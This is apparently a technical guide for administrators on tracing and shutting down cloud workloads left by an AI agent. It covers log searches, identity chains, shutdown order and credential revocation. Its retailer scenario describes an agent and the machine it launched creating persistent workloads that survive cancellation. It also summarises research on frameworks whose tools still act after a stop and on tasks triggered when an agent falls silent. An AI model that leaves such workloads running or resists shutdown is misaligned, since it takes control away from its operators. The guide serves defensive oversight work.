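At 10:52, the program on the order-processing machine created a sixth workload, a function to retry orders the program had failed to read. It used the machine's own role to do this, so a search for the agent's requests won't find the function.

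### What each record contains

The administrator can search the event log, the bill and an inventory of current resources. Each cloud service lists its own resources, and tools such as AWS Resource Explorer, Azure Resource Graph and Google's Cloud Asset Inventory combine many of these lists.

The table shows what the administrator could find in each record the next morning.

| Workload | Event log | Inventory | Bill |
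|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | AWS entry with the agent's key | On the list of machines | About $4.80 a day |
| Hourly function | AWS entries for the function and its schedule | On two lists, one for functions and one for schedules | Cents, or nothing |
| Kubernetes Deployment | Only in the cluster's own audit log, if someone has turned it on | In the cluster, but not on AWS's lists | Part of the cost of the cluster's nodes |
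| GitHub workflow | GitHub's records, plus an AWS entry if a job has exchanged its token for a role | A file in the repository | On GitHub's bill, if anywhere |
| Cron entry | Nothing | A line in a file on the old server | Nothing for the entry itself |
| Retry function | AWS entry with the machine's role | On the list of functions | Cents, or nothing |

The event log is the best place to start because it normally connects a resource to whoever requested it. But it records only requests to the platform. The agent wrote the cron entry to the server's own disk, so AWS received no request to log.

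An inventory includes old workloads whose log entries have expired, but leaves out anything that no longer exists. If the agent ran a container for three minutes to create a user, the inventory would list the user but not the container.

The cloud bill covers every region and service, so the administrator doesn't have to know where to look. For example, a retailer that operates only in Ireland should investigate any charge from São Paulo. However, the bill arrives late, and cheap workloads are easy to miss in it.

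TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) describes a preview of an AWS agent that uses the event log to trace changes in costs to the users or roles behind them. The retry function's few cents probably wouldn't prompt a trace, and any trace would end at the machine's role.

### The search procedure

The administrator has to search for the agent's requests, then for the requests of everything the agent launched, and so on:

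1. List every identity the agent had, including its accounts on other platforms, with their keys and sessions.
2. Search the log for any credentials, users or roles that these identities obtained or created, and add them to the list.
3. For each identity, list the requests that created, changed or scheduled a workload, from the time the agent first had access until now.
4. Look up the identities that each of those workloads can use, and add them to the list.
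5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the new identities until a round adds nothing.
6. Compare the results with the inventory and the bill, and trace any unexplained resource back to its creator.

Step 2 matters because a key can be used to get other credentials. AWS's *Persistence*, part of a catalogue of intruder techniques, describes how a user's long-term key can be used to request temporary credentials. These last 12 hours by default and up to 36, and they remain valid even if the customer deactivates or deletes the original key. If the agent obtained a 36-hour set at 10:10, it could launch workloads until 22:10 the next day unless the administrator also denied the user's permissions.

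If an agent obtained new credentials, they have their own key ID, so searching for the original key's ID misses anything the agent launched with them. The security company Rapid7's guide *Investigating Persistence Mechanisms in AWS* (2026) recommends finding the request that produced the new credentials, taking their key ID from AWS's response, and searching for that ID.

In step 3, these are some of the events to look for on AWS:

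| What the agent may have done | Event names |
|---|---|
| Started machines | RunInstances, CreateFleet, CreateAutoScalingGroup |
| Created or changed functions | CreateFunction20150331, UpdateFunctionCode20150331v2 |
| Started containers | RunTask, CreateService |
| Scheduled work | CreateSchedule, PutRule, PutTargets |
| Applied a template | CreateStack, UpdateStack |
| Run commands on an existing machine | SendCommand |
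| Obtained or created other identities | AssumeRole, GetSessionToken, GetFederationToken, CreateAccessKey, CreateUser, CreateRole |

Lambda's event names can include a date, so an exact search for "CreateFunction" finds nothing.

Filters can also hide important events. To reduce noise, some of Rapid7's sample searches leave out requests whose names begin with "Get", "List" or "Describe", since most of these only read information. This also leaves out GetSessionToken and GetFederationToken, so the administrator has to search for them separately.

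The table includes changes because an agent can put its program into an existing function. Lambda keeps numbered versions of a function's code, and a trigger can point to an old one. Rapid7 advises investigators to read the version that the trigger runs, because a later version may look legitimate.

### The search on the retailer's systems

In the first round, the administrator searches for activity by the agent's own accounts. The AWS log shows that the agent launched the machine at 10:06 and created the function and its schedule at 10:13. If the cluster keeps an audit log, that log shows the Deployment at 10:20. The repository's history shows the new workflow file at 10:27. The administrator finds the cron entry only by logging in to the old server and reading its cron tables.

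In the second round, the administrator searches for the identities of these workloads. A machine's session name is its identifier, and AWS's event history shows it as the user name, so searching for the identifier finds the machine's requests under every set of credentials it has had. One of these requests created the retry function at 10:52. The machine passed its own role to the function and added a rule that starts it whenever a new file of failed orders arrives.

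The third round covers the retry function. It has the same role as the machine, but Lambda uses the function's name as the session name, so the administrator can tell its requests from the machine's. The function has created nothing, so the search stops.

| Round | Identity | What it created |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's AWS user | Virtual machine, hourly function, schedule |
| 1 | The agent's accounts on the cluster, GitHub and the old server | Deployment, workflow, cron entry |
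| 2 | The machine's session | Retry function and its rule |
| 2 | The hourly function, the schedule's role, the dashboard's service account, the nightly job and the server's local user | Nothing |
| 3 | The retry function's session | Nothing |

An administrator who searched only between 10:00 and 10:40 would have missed the retry function, even with the right identity.

The search can also stop too early because log entries arrive late. If the administrator searches for the machine's requests at 10:55, the 10:52 entry may still be missing, so the round appears to find nothing new. The administrator should repeat the last round after at least the platform's usual logging delay, and again after the machine and the other workloads have stopped, since they could create new resources until then.

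Each item on the list should include the chain that led to it, such as "agent, machine, retry function". If the administrator can't connect an item to the agent, it may belong to someone else.

To trace an unexpected machine, AWS tells the administrator to search the event history for the machine's identifier, open the entry for its launch, note the key that signed the request, and then search for everything else done with that key. These instructions cover long-term keys. If a role launched the machine, the administrator also has to find out who was using the role.

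A company that keeps its own list of launches outside the agent can check the results against it.

### Callers, creators and retention

The platforms differ in how they identify a caller and how long they keep the evidence.

| Platform | Field that identifies the caller | Creator information on the resource | Default retention | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | userIdentity | Tags for stacks and Auto Scaling groups, and an optional creator tag in billing reports | 90 days | About 5 minutes on average |
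| Azure | caller, with details in claims | A createdBy value on some types of resource | 90 days | 3 to 20 minutes |
| Google Cloud | principalEmail | A created-by value on machines in managed groups | 400 days for administrative changes | No fixed figure |
| Kubernetes | user.username | Owner references, but no user name | The operator decides | Depends on how the operator collects the log |

On AWS, the userIdentity field in a CloudTrail record shows which kind of credential signed a request. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists the type "IAMUser" for a user's long-term key and "AssumedRole" for a role's temporary credentials. If a program on the machine uses a copy of the agent's key, its requests appear under the agent's user. If it uses the machine's role, they appear under the role, and the ec2RoleDelivery field shows that the credentials came from the metadata service. An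 administrator can therefore tell whether the machine depends on its role or on a copied key.

For requests from Lambda functions, the credentialsIssuedTo field can identify the function, which helps when several functions share a role. The sessionIssuer field identifies the role.

AWS keeps 90 days of management events for every account without any setup. It says this history remains available after a customer stops or deletes a trail, which is AWS's term for a continuing copy of the log. An agent with permission to change trails therefore can't use that permission to erase the history.

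The default history is slow to search. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* explains that each search covers one account and one region and can filter on only one attribute besides time. AWS turns on 17 regions by default. If the retailer has two accounts and searches for the five AWS identities in the rounds above, it needs:

2 × 17 × 5 = 170 searches

A script can run them, but someone searching by hand will probably check only the usual region.

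A multi-region trail avoids most of this work, but the customer has to create it before the incident. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* recommends one because it covers every region enabled in the account. A company with many accounts can create an organisation trail, which the individual accounts can't change or delete. AWS delivers entries about five minutes after a request on average but doesn't guarantee that time. Tracebit, a security company, measured the delay and confirmed AWS's average.

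AWS can also tag a resource with its creator. The customer has to turn this on in the billing settings, and it covers only resources created afterwards in certain services. The tag appears in billing reports, so the customer can use it to trace an unfamiliar charge to a user or role after the 90 days.

**On Azure**, Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* says that customers can't change or delete entries, and that the log is the only place that stores a resource's creator. Azure keeps entries for 90 days, so if the agent created a machine on 5 March and nobody exported the log, the entry disappears around 3 June. Some resource types have their own createdBy value, which is still worth checking after that.

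Microsoft's *Azure Activity Log event schema* describes the caller field as a user's email address or another name for the identity that sent the request. The claims field contains details from the token, including the application that requested it. Entries from the same larger operation share a correlationId, so an administrator who finds one machine created from a template can search for that ID to find the rest.

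Each entry has one timestamp for the event and another for when the entry became available. The gap is 19 seconds in Microsoft's sample entry, but Microsoft gives the usual range as 3 to 20 minutes, so the administrator should wait at least 20 minutes before treating an empty search as final.

The same value may also appear with different capitalization in an exported copy of the log, so Microsoft advises customers to ignore case when they search it.

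**Google Cloud** keeps a log of administrative changes that customers can't turn off. Each entry's principalEmail field contains the email address of the person or service account that sent the request. If the agent used its own identity to obtain credentials for a service account, the entry can also list the identities involved, which helps the administrator trace the service account's requests to the agent.

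Google stores logs of data access separately. Customers have to turn most of them on, and Google keeps them for 30 days by default.

The Kubernetes audit log records requests to the API server. The user.username field contains the agent's name for the 10:20 request and a controller's name for the later requests that created pods. If two pods share a service account, the entry usually includes the pod's name too, so the administrator can see which pod sent the request.

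The audit log may not show which service account a Deployment uses, because at the "Metadata" level Kubernetes logs who did what and when but not the contents of the request. The administrator then has to look at the Deployment itself, which is impossible if someone has already deleted it.

### When the agent shares an identity

A shared identity makes the first round much harder.

Suppose the agent and the retailer's web shop both take on a role called "order-reader". A search for the role returns requests from both, so everything the web shop has created would be listed with the agent's resources. Searching for the agent's sessions separates the two. The sessions may have recognisable names, but many programs generate session names automatically, and the caller can choose any name the role allows. It is more reliable to find the AssumeRole requests the agent sent, collect the key IDs from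 AWS's responses, and search for those IDs.

This fails if both programs start with the same long-term key, because their AssumeRole requests come from the same user. The administrator has to compare times and network addresses, then ask the web shop's owners which launches were theirs.

AWS's source identity label, described earlier, makes this simpler if the retailer requires it for the agent's sessions. One search on a trail can then find the agent's requests under every role it took on. The search doesn't find the retry function, because the machine's credentials don't have the label.

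It is even harder to find what an agent launched when it works under a person's own account. AWS notes that coding assistants on a developer's computer use whatever credentials the developer sets up, often those of an administrator or a shared role. The log then contains the developer's name whether the developer or the agent acted.

When an agent uses a person's account, log details may help tell their requests apart. AWS entries can include the sign-in session behind a request, which separates the two if the agent signed in on its own. Entries also identify the program that sent the request, but the program supplies that information and can change it. In Microsoft's sample Azure entry, the caller is "rob@contoso.com". If Rob and his agent both use Azure's command-line tool, their entries will show the same caller and the same application ID.

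When an agent has used a person's account, the administrator should treat every launch from that account during the agent's session as the agent's until the account's owner claims it. If an analyst's account created eleven resources between 10:00 and 10:40 and the analyst recognises eight, the other three go on the list of the agent's resources, along with their identities.

### Can a log show that an agent made the request?

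By late 2026, the three largest clouds can mark some agent activity, but the marks cover only part of what an agent can do.

An agent can call AWS services through MCP servers that AWS runs. These servers add two labels to the requests they forward, so that customers can give agents narrower permissions than people. An agent can't fake or remove the labels because AWS adds them itself. In the event log, the invokedBy field for a forwarded request contains the server's name, such as "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com".

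For a customer's own MCP servers, AWS suggests changing the server to add tags when it assumes a role. The tags appear in the log entry for the AssumeRole request, and the administrator can use that entry to trace the session's later requests.

Customers may not have the marked entries when they need them. AWS says it treats requests forwarded by its MCP servers as data events, which the default history leaves out and a trail includes only if the customer turns them on. AWS's example is a request to read a file, which would be a data event anyway, so it's unclear whether the default history also leaves out a request to start a machine. The retailer can find out by starting a small machine through the server and searching the history for it.

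The tool calls themselves have log entries too. AWS's example for its main MCP server is another data event, which contains an exact copy of the request's inputs and a session ID. For the MCP server of SageMaker Unified Studio, a service for data and AI work, AWS shows a tool call as a management event, so customers need to check which event type each server they use produces.

Google Cloud says it adds "/mcp" to the service name in log entries for requests made through its MCP servers. Requests that need permission to make administrative changes, which should include starting a machine, go into a log that is always on, but customers have to turn on the log for requests that only read data.

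Microsoft marks the agent's identity, not each request. According to Microsoft, agent identities in Entra, its directory service, have an agentType value in the audit log. The sign-in log also has an "Is Agent" filter. An administrator can use these to list a company's agents, then search the Azure activity log for calls made by each one. This works only if the company gave the agent this kind of identity, because an agent with an ordinary account appears as "notAgentic".

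Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing monitoring rules don't recognise the new values. A company could therefore log these values but receive no alerts based on them.

An agent can also avoid the marks on AWS unintentionally. Many agents can run commands on a computer, and if one starts a machine with AWS's command-line tool, the request doesn't pass through an MCP server. AWS acknowledges this and recommends designing agents to use MCP servers, run by either AWS or the customer, instead of direct access where possible.

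The mark is also missing from a workload's own requests. In an example from Pico's *AWS marked the agent traffic*, an agent calls a function through an AWS MCP server. That call has the mark, but when the function deletes a file, it uses its own role and the request has no mark. Pico sells a competing way to record what agents do, but its example agrees with AWS's own account of how Lambda uses roles. AWS's sample log entry for a tool call contains a session ID, so Pico's claim that the log doesn't group an agent's calls into sessions isn't true of every entry.

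If the retailer's agent had used AWS's server at 10:06 and 10:13, the administrator could have used the marks to identify the machine and the hourly function as an agent's work, even under an analyst's account. The marks wouldn't have identified the retry function, so the administrator would still have needed the second and third rounds.

### Launches by other services

A search for an agent's credentials can miss workloads that another service started. In the 2025 mining campaign, a search for the stolen key would find the requests that created the Auto Scaling groups but might miss the launches of their machines, because Auto Scaling uses its own role.

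When AWS Auto Scaling launches a machine, the invokedBy field in the launch log entry identifies Auto Scaling, and a tag on the machine gives the name of its group. The administrator can use the tag to find the group and then search for whoever created it. On Google Cloud, the created-by value on a machine in a managed group also identifies the group.

CloudFormation also starts resources for its callers. One CreateStack request can produce many further log entries, and AWS says the invokedBy field shows when a service took the action. The resources have a tag with the stack's name, so if an agent launches templates repeatedly, as the DN42 agent did, the administrator can list the stacks and then everything in each.

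A list of only individual machines leaves out the group or stack that can create more of them, so the administrator should list that group or stack as a workload too.

### Regions and accounts that nobody searched

Most AWS services keep a separate inventory for each region. If the agent launched a machine in Ohio because the type it wanted was unavailable in Ireland, the machine doesn't appear in Ireland's inventory or event history. AWS records IAM requests in Northern Virginia's event history wherever the caller is, so an administrator who searches only Ireland's history would not see that the agent had created a user.

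An agent could also have created another AWS account. AWS warns that someone with the right permissions can create an account inside a company's organisation, using the company's payment method. The company's alarms may not cover the new account. The request to create the account appears in the log of the account that sent it, and any charges from the new account appear on the organisation's combined bill.

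A similar problem exists with Azure subscriptions, which are units for grouping and billing resources, and with Google Cloud projects. The administrator should first list them all, including new ones, and then check the agent's permissions in each.

### Clusters without an audit log

Kubernetes doesn't keep an audit log unless an operator configures one. On Amazon's managed service, EKS, the customer has to turn the log on, and doing so after an incident doesn't recover earlier requests. Google's managed service records changes to a cluster's objects by default.

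Without the log, the retailer's administrator can still list every object that appeared after 10:00 and compare them with the files the company uses to set up its cluster. The sales dashboard isn't in those files, so the agent may have created it. The dashboard's pods and ReplicaSet have owner references that lead back to the Deployment, but the Deployment doesn't record who created it. It may list the program that last changed it, such as Kubernetes's command-line tool, which the agent and the company's engineers might both use.

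Creation times don't show edits. If the agent changed an older Deployment at 10:30, the Deployment still has its original creation date. But changing its pod template creates a new ReplicaSet, so the administrator should check ReplicaSet creation dates too.

Kubernetes also keeps short messages about recent activity, called events. It deletes them after an hour by default, so messages about the dashboard's creation at 10:20 are gone by 11:20. The administrator should copy them before starting any slower steps.

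### Cron entries and copies of a disk

Cloud logs may not record a cron entry, so the administrator has to check each server the agent could reach. Each server's login records show when the agent connected. If the agent used AWS Systems Manager instead, the AWS log should have an entry for SendCommand or a remote session.

On each server, the administrator should read every user's cron table, the system-wide cron tables, and both system and user systemd timers. A cron table modified at 10:34 is consistent with the agent's session, but anyone who can write to the file can also change its recorded time. Many systems log each command that cron starts, and these logs can reveal jobs since removed.

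Backups of the disk need checking too. If the retailer's nightly backup ran after 10:34, it contains the cron entry. A technician who builds a new server from that backup next year will start the log copy again, even though the administrator removed the original entry.

### Workloads on other companies' platforms

An agent may have started something on a platform whose records the retailer doesn't usually check, such as a second cloud provider, a small hosting company or the scheduler of an agent product. Each has its own log and retention period. On GitHub, the organisation's audit log goes back 180 days and can show whether the agent registered a self-hosted runner. The repository's history shows changes to workflow files, and the administrator should check it on every branch.

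If the retailer kept a record of the agent's tool calls, it is a good source of leads. It may be incomplete, because a single call can run a script that contacts several services.

The administrator can also check the accounts whose keys the agent could read. AWS logs a GetSecretValue request when a program reads a password or key from AWS Secrets Manager. A filter that excludes "Get" events would hide this entry too. If the agent read a hosting company's key at 10:18, the administrator should sign in to that company's console and look for new machines. Reading a key from an ordinary file leaves no such entry, so the retailer has to check every provider whose key was in a file the agent could open.

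## How are the workloads stopped, and in what order?

By 11:20, the retailer's administrator has a list of six workloads: the order-processing machine, the hourly function, the sales dashboard, the nightly GitHub workflow, the cron entry, and the retry function that the machine created at 10:52. Deleting them in list order could fail because some of them can recreate others.

A safer order begins with whatever can start new things:

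1. Stop the agent and block new launches.
2. Remove triggers and controllers.
3. Lift any protection against termination.
4. Stop or isolate the workloads.
5. Cut off the credentials that the workloads already hold.
6. Search again.

An agent can create a schedule, a schedule can start a function, and a running machine can renew its credentials. If the administrator leaves the agent, schedule or machine until later, it can undo the shutdown steps already taken.

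AWS's playbook for compromised credentials uses a different order. The customer deactivates the key, revokes the sessions of the affected roles, isolates machines, and then removes everything the key created, in every region. This order suits a theft, where the urgent danger is the thief's copy of the credentials, better than it suits leftover workloads, because a machine with an attached role regains access when its credentials next renew. The playbook's list of resources to check includes machines, disks and functions, but not schedules or Auto Scaling groups.

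### Does cancelling an agent's run stop it?

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that runs the model, calls the tools and offers a way to cancel a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether cancelled runs really stop in six open-source frameworks.

The tests didn't use an AI model. Khan, an independent researcher, built a very small workflow in each framework, with an ordinary function as the tool. The function added a line to a log when a real tool would have sent an email or taken a payment. In the cancellation test, Khan cancelled the run while the tool was working. The framework failed if it notified the calling program that the run was over and the line appeared afterward. The timeout test was the same, except that a deadline passed while the tool was working.

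| Framework | Did the tool take effect after cancellation? | Did the tool take effect after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | No if asynchronous; it refuses to put a timeout on other tools |
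| CrewAI | Yes on a worker thread | The tool finished first, and only then did CrewAI report the timeout |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes, even if asynchronous | Yes |

In at least one set-up of each of the six frameworks, a tool can still take effect after cancellation. In Python, the framework can interrupt an asynchronous tool at the points where it pauses. Other tools often run on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program, and the thread keeps going after the framework cancels the run. Someone pressing a stop button can't see which kind of tool the agent is using.

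The timeout results are less directly comparable. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program.

Pausing an agent is no safer. Five of the frameworks can ask a person to approve an action before it happens, but in all five, another action that the agent had started at the same time went ahead during the wait. Khan then connected four real models to LangGraph and gave them tasks chosen to provoke this, and an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a benchmark that Khan didn't write, the models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, so the problem is probably rarer in ordinary use.

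These results concern the agent's own run. The late effects were lines in a log inside the same program, and Khan left out agent platforms that run on a vendor's servers. Khan also estimates that a late cancellation lets through only the one action already in progress. If the retailer had only cancelled the agent's run at 10:40, that action might have been a request that started a machine a few seconds later. Once AWS has accepted the request, the machine is no longer part of the run, so even a framework with perfect cancellation would leave it running.

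Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. After a run is cancelled, the gate refuses any further actions from that run. In tests, the gate blocked every failure, provided that no action could bypass it. The cloud can similarly block launches, because it checks the permissions behind every request regardless of what the framework has reported.

### Blocking new launches

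The administrator should therefore both cancel the run and deny launches in the cloud account. On AWS, the administrator can attach a policy to the agent's identities to deny starting machines, creating functions and schedules, passing roles, and creating users or keys.

The policy should also cover the identities of everything on the list, because the machine can create functions without the agent. If the administrator leaves this until the end and deletes the retry function at 11:50, the program on the machine may detect that the function is missing and create it again at 11:52.

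At this point the policy should deny only launches, not access to data, so that customers can still place orders if the retailer's web shop shares the machine's role. A deployment system that shares the role can't release new software until the administrator removes the policy, but a delay of an hour or two is usually tolerable.

The policy doesn't stop Auto Scaling, which launches machines under a role of its own, or a Kubernetes controller that replaces pods.

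### A task that starts when the agent falls silent

Stopping the agent can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Engineers use this arrangement, for example, to have a spare server take over when another fails, so an agent could set it up as a sensible precaution.

Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, proposes a pattern called coordinated shutdown for tests of AI systems. The test environment keeps records of the work each agent starts or delegates, including its schedules and the permissions they use. The agents can't change these records. When a test has to end, a shutdown controller uses the records to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart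 the work.

In the example of the regular signal, the controller has to disable the waiting task before it stops the agent. If people still need a service that the agent provides, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

Lu's article describes the pattern but doesn't test it. The article notes that if records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks, and that it can't undo changes the agent has already made to another organisation's systems.

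Malware has already used a similar trigger. In May 2026, attackers put malicious code into more than 170 open-source packages in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign. According to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, the code stole developers' credentials and left a program on their computers that checked every 60 seconds, for 24 hours, whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If someone revoked the token, the program deleted everything in the developer's home folder. The security company Akamai also reported this behavior.

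Infinum, a software company, first told all its engineers not to revoke tokens or end processes on their own. It then scanned every computer centrally. Its plan for an infected computer was to disconnect it from the network, copy its disk and confirm that the trigger was inactive, and only then replace the credentials. The scan found no infected computers, so Infinum never used this plan. Disconnecting a computer would be risky if the program on it treated a lost connection as a revoked token.

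Neither source describes an AI agent that set up such a task. For an ordinary agent, leaving its access open seems more dangerous than a hidden task, so a long investigation before revoking the credential is hard to justify. If there is time, the administrator can block launches while the agent keeps running, check the list for anything that monitors the agent, and then stop the agent. Signs of malware justify more caution.

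The retailer revoked the agent's credential at 10:40 without checking for workloads set to start when the agent became inactive. Any such workloads have probably started by now, so the administrator should look closely at launches after 10:40.

### Triggers and controllers

The administrator next removes whatever can start or replace workloads, because workloads deleted before this step can come back. The retailer's GitHub workflow, for example, rebuilds the dashboard at 02:00. If the workflow also installs the new version on the cluster and the administrator deletes only the dashboard's Deployment in the afternoon, the dashboard would be running again the next morning.

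Disabling a trigger is easier to reverse than deleting it, but re-enabling one can have side effects. On Kubernetes, a CronJob creates Jobs on a schedule, and each Job runs one or more pods until they finish. According to Kubernetes' *CronJob*, suspending a CronJob doesn't affect Jobs that have already started. If someone later resumes it and it has no deadline for late starts, Kubernetes immediately starts work that it missed. An hourly job that an administrator suspends on Friday could therefore run as soon as a colleague re-enables it on Monday, without waiting for the next hour.

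Suspending a Job makes its controller delete the Job's active pods, according to *KEP-2232*, the Kubernetes design proposal for this feature. Deleting the pods by hand doesn't work, because the Job starts new ones to replace them. To stop work that a CronJob has already started, the administrator has to suspend or delete the Job as well as the CronJob.

On GitHub, disabling a workflow prevents new runs without deleting its file. The administrator should do this before cancelling a run in progress, or a code push could start another one.

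Cancelling a run may not stop all of it. According to GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference*, GitHub first rechecks each job's conditions and lets any job set to run "always" continue. For other jobs, it signals the current step to end, sends a stronger signal after 7.5 seconds, and ends the step's processes 2.5 seconds after that. After five minutes it forcibly ends anything marked for cancellation, but it doesn't mark jobs that continue because of their conditions. GitHub (2023) added a "force-cancel" request that ignores these conditions, and advises customers to use it only when an ordinary cancellation fails.

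Removing a controller can also destroy evidence. Setting the size of an Auto Scaling group to zero terminates its machines, and deleting a Deployment deletes its pods. To examine a machine or pod, the administrator should first detach it from its group or ReplicaSet. They should also save a copy of each schedule, group or Deployment before deleting it, because its settings show which identity its workloads used.

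### Protection against termination

The intruders in the 2025 mining campaign used a setting called termination protection to slow down the clean-up. It is meant to prevent someone from deleting a machine by accident, and an agent may turn it on for that reason.

According to AWS's *Change instance termination protection*, one protected machine can also block the termination of others. Suppose an administrator asks AWS to terminate four machines in a single request, with two in one availability zone (a separate group of data centres) and two in another, and one of the four is protected. AWS terminates both machines in the zone without the protected machine, terminates neither in the other zone, and reports the whole request as failed. The administrator may then conclude that all four machines are still there, although two are gone, along with any evidence on them.

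AWS has a separate setting called stop protection, which also blocks termination through the console, the command line and the API but doesn't turn on the termination-protection setting. A clean-up script that checks only for termination protection would find it off and still fail to terminate the machine. AWS's troubleshooting advice is to check both.

Termination protection doesn't stop Auto Scaling from removing machines when a group shrinks, so reducing the mining campaign's 14 groups to zero should have removed their machines without anyone lifting the protection on each one. The intruders had also launched machines directly, outside any group, and an administrator would have had to deal with those one by one. AWS doesn't allow termination protection on Spot Instances, the discounted spare capacity that some of the groups used.

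Auto Scaling also lets a customer protect particular machines from removal when a group shrinks. AWS's *Design your applications to gracefully handle instance termination* describes a policy that keeps a machine if its shutdown procedure doesn't finish properly. After reducing a group to zero, the administrator should therefore check that its machines are gone.

The administrator has to lift these protections before terminating the machines, and can safely do so even before removing triggers and controllers. If they forget, the machines keep running and adding to the bill until someone notices the failed termination requests.

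### What stops each kind of workload

The table below separates the actions that end a workload from those that leave it running or able to return.

| Workload | What stops it | What only appears to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Terminating it through the cloud platform | Shutting it down from inside, which by default leaves a stopped machine that someone can restart |
| Machines in an Auto Scaling group | Reducing the group to zero or deleting it | Terminating the machines one at a time, because the group replaces them |
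| Serverless function | Deleting the function and its triggers | Deleting only its schedule, because another trigger or caller can still start it |
| Kubernetes Deployment | Deleting the Deployment and its dependent objects | Deleting its pods, because new ones replace them |
| Kubernetes Job | Suspending or deleting the Job | Deleting its pod |
| Kubernetes CronJob | Deleting the CronJob and any Jobs it has started | Suspending the CronJob while a Job is running |
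| GitHub workflow | Disabling the workflow, then cancelling its current runs | Doing only one of these, or cancelling a job that its author set to run "always" |
| Cron entry | Removing the line and ending any command it has already started | Locking the password of the account it uses |

Shutting a machine down from inside is unreliable for another reason. According to AWS's *Change instance initiated shutdown behavior*, the Linux "halt" command leaves the machine running with its processor idle. The machine may stop responding, so a technician could easily think it is off.

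Kubernetes can also stop listing a pod whose program is still running. When an administrator force-deletes a pod that seems stuck, Kubernetes removes it from its records without waiting for confirmation that its processes have ended. If the pod's node has lost its connection to the cluster, the program may keep running there. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* warns that a replacement pod can then run alongside the original.

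For a pod on a node that has lost its connection, Kubernetes recommends deleting the node's record if the node is definitely dead, or restoring the connection if the problem is in the network. When the connection returns, the kubelet on the node shuts the pod down properly. An administrator who needs to stop the pod quickly can also switch off the node, but that stops everything else on it.

Deleting a function may not end a run that has already started. An ordinary Lambda run can last up to 15 minutes, so the administrator should wait that long after the deletion before assuming that all runs have ended.

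### Should a machine be terminated or isolated?

Terminating a machine stops its program and its charges, and prevents it from renewing credentials. It also destroys everything in the machine's memory and, by default, its main disk. Copying the disk beforehand saves the files but not the memory.

The administrator can instead isolate the machine. AWS's playbook recommends replacing the machine's security groups, which are its firewall rules, with one that blocks traffic in both directions. The program keeps running, so an investigator can still examine its memory, but it can't make new connections to the company's storage or the internet. Existing connections may stay open after the change, so the administrator should check that traffic has stopped.

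An isolated machine still adds to the bill. It also still receives new credentials for its role, because the metadata service is local to the machine. It can't use them while isolated, but it could if a technician restored its old firewall rules. Isolation can also cut off the remote access that investigators need, so they should arrange another way in beforehand.

The order also matters if the machine belongs to an Auto Scaling group, because a machine without a network connection may fail the group's health checks. The group would then terminate it, even with termination protection on, and start a replacement, so the administrator would lose the evidence and still have a running workload.

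For the retailer, isolating the order-processing machine seems worthwhile. The machine costs about $4.80 a day, and its memory and files might list the orders it has processed, which the AWS event log doesn't do by default.

Isolating every machine would make much less sense after the mining campaign. At the earlier estimate of $1 an hour each, 280 isolated machines would cost $6,720 a day, and they would all contain nearly the same evidence. A customer could keep three of them isolated for $72 a day and terminate the rest.

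Stopping a machine preserves its disk and ends the computing charges, but erases its memory. If anyone starts the machine again, it regains its access.

### Cutting off the credentials already issued

Copies of a workload's credentials may still work after the workload has stopped. A copy of the order-processing machine's credentials works until about 16:06, even if the administrator terminates the machine at noon.

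Revoking sessions cuts off copied credentials, but a machine that is still running can obtain new ones. Waiting until the machine is gone makes the revocation permanent, but it also gives anyone with a copy more time to use it. If there are signs that someone has copied the credentials, the administrator should revoke the sessions immediately and again after stopping the machine.

This is harder if other services use the same role. Suppose the retailer's web shop shares the order-processing machine's role. The administrator has several options at noon, after isolating the machine:

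| Action | Effect on copied credentials | Effect on the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the credentials to expire | They work for about four more hours | None |
| Deny the machine's named session | They stop working | None |
| Revoke all the role's sessions | They stop working | It loses access until its machines renew their credentials, perhaps for hours |
| Deny the role everything | They stop working | It loses access until the administrator gives it another role |

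Denying the named session is clearly the best of these options when it covers everything the agent left running. The denial must also cover the retry function, which uses the same role but has its own session name. It would miss any other role that the machine's program had assumed, so the administrator should first check the event log for requests to assume one.

If the log is incomplete, the administrator may have to abandon the role by moving the web shop to a new role and then denying everything to the old one. The web shop's programs may keep the old role's credentials after the move, as in Mogull's test, so there should be a gap between the two steps. The administrator could wait about six hours for the programs to pick up new credentials, or restart them one at a time and check that they are using the new role.

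The choice depends on which loss would be greater. If the role can read customers' payment records and someone has probably copied its credentials, an hour without the web shop may be the smaller loss. If the only concern is a leftover machine that the administrator has already isolated, shutting down the shop gains very little.

The dashboard's pods need different timing because someone who copied a pod token may be able to exchange it for AWS credentials until it expires. If the administrator deletes the Deployment at 11:40, the newest token may last until 12:40. Revoking the AWS role's sessions at 12:45 also blocks any credentials obtained with a copied token during that hour.

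### Searching again

The administrator should then repeat the search, because the first list may be missing late log entries and anything the workloads created before launches were blocked.

Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes an intrusion that began on 11 May 2026, as part of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign. Malicious code ran on the monitoring software company's self-hosted runners and stole credentials. Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed the code had taken, but missed one. Three days later, an intruder used that credential to make changes under the name of an automated Grafana Labs account and began copying the company's code repositories. The company then received a ransom demand.

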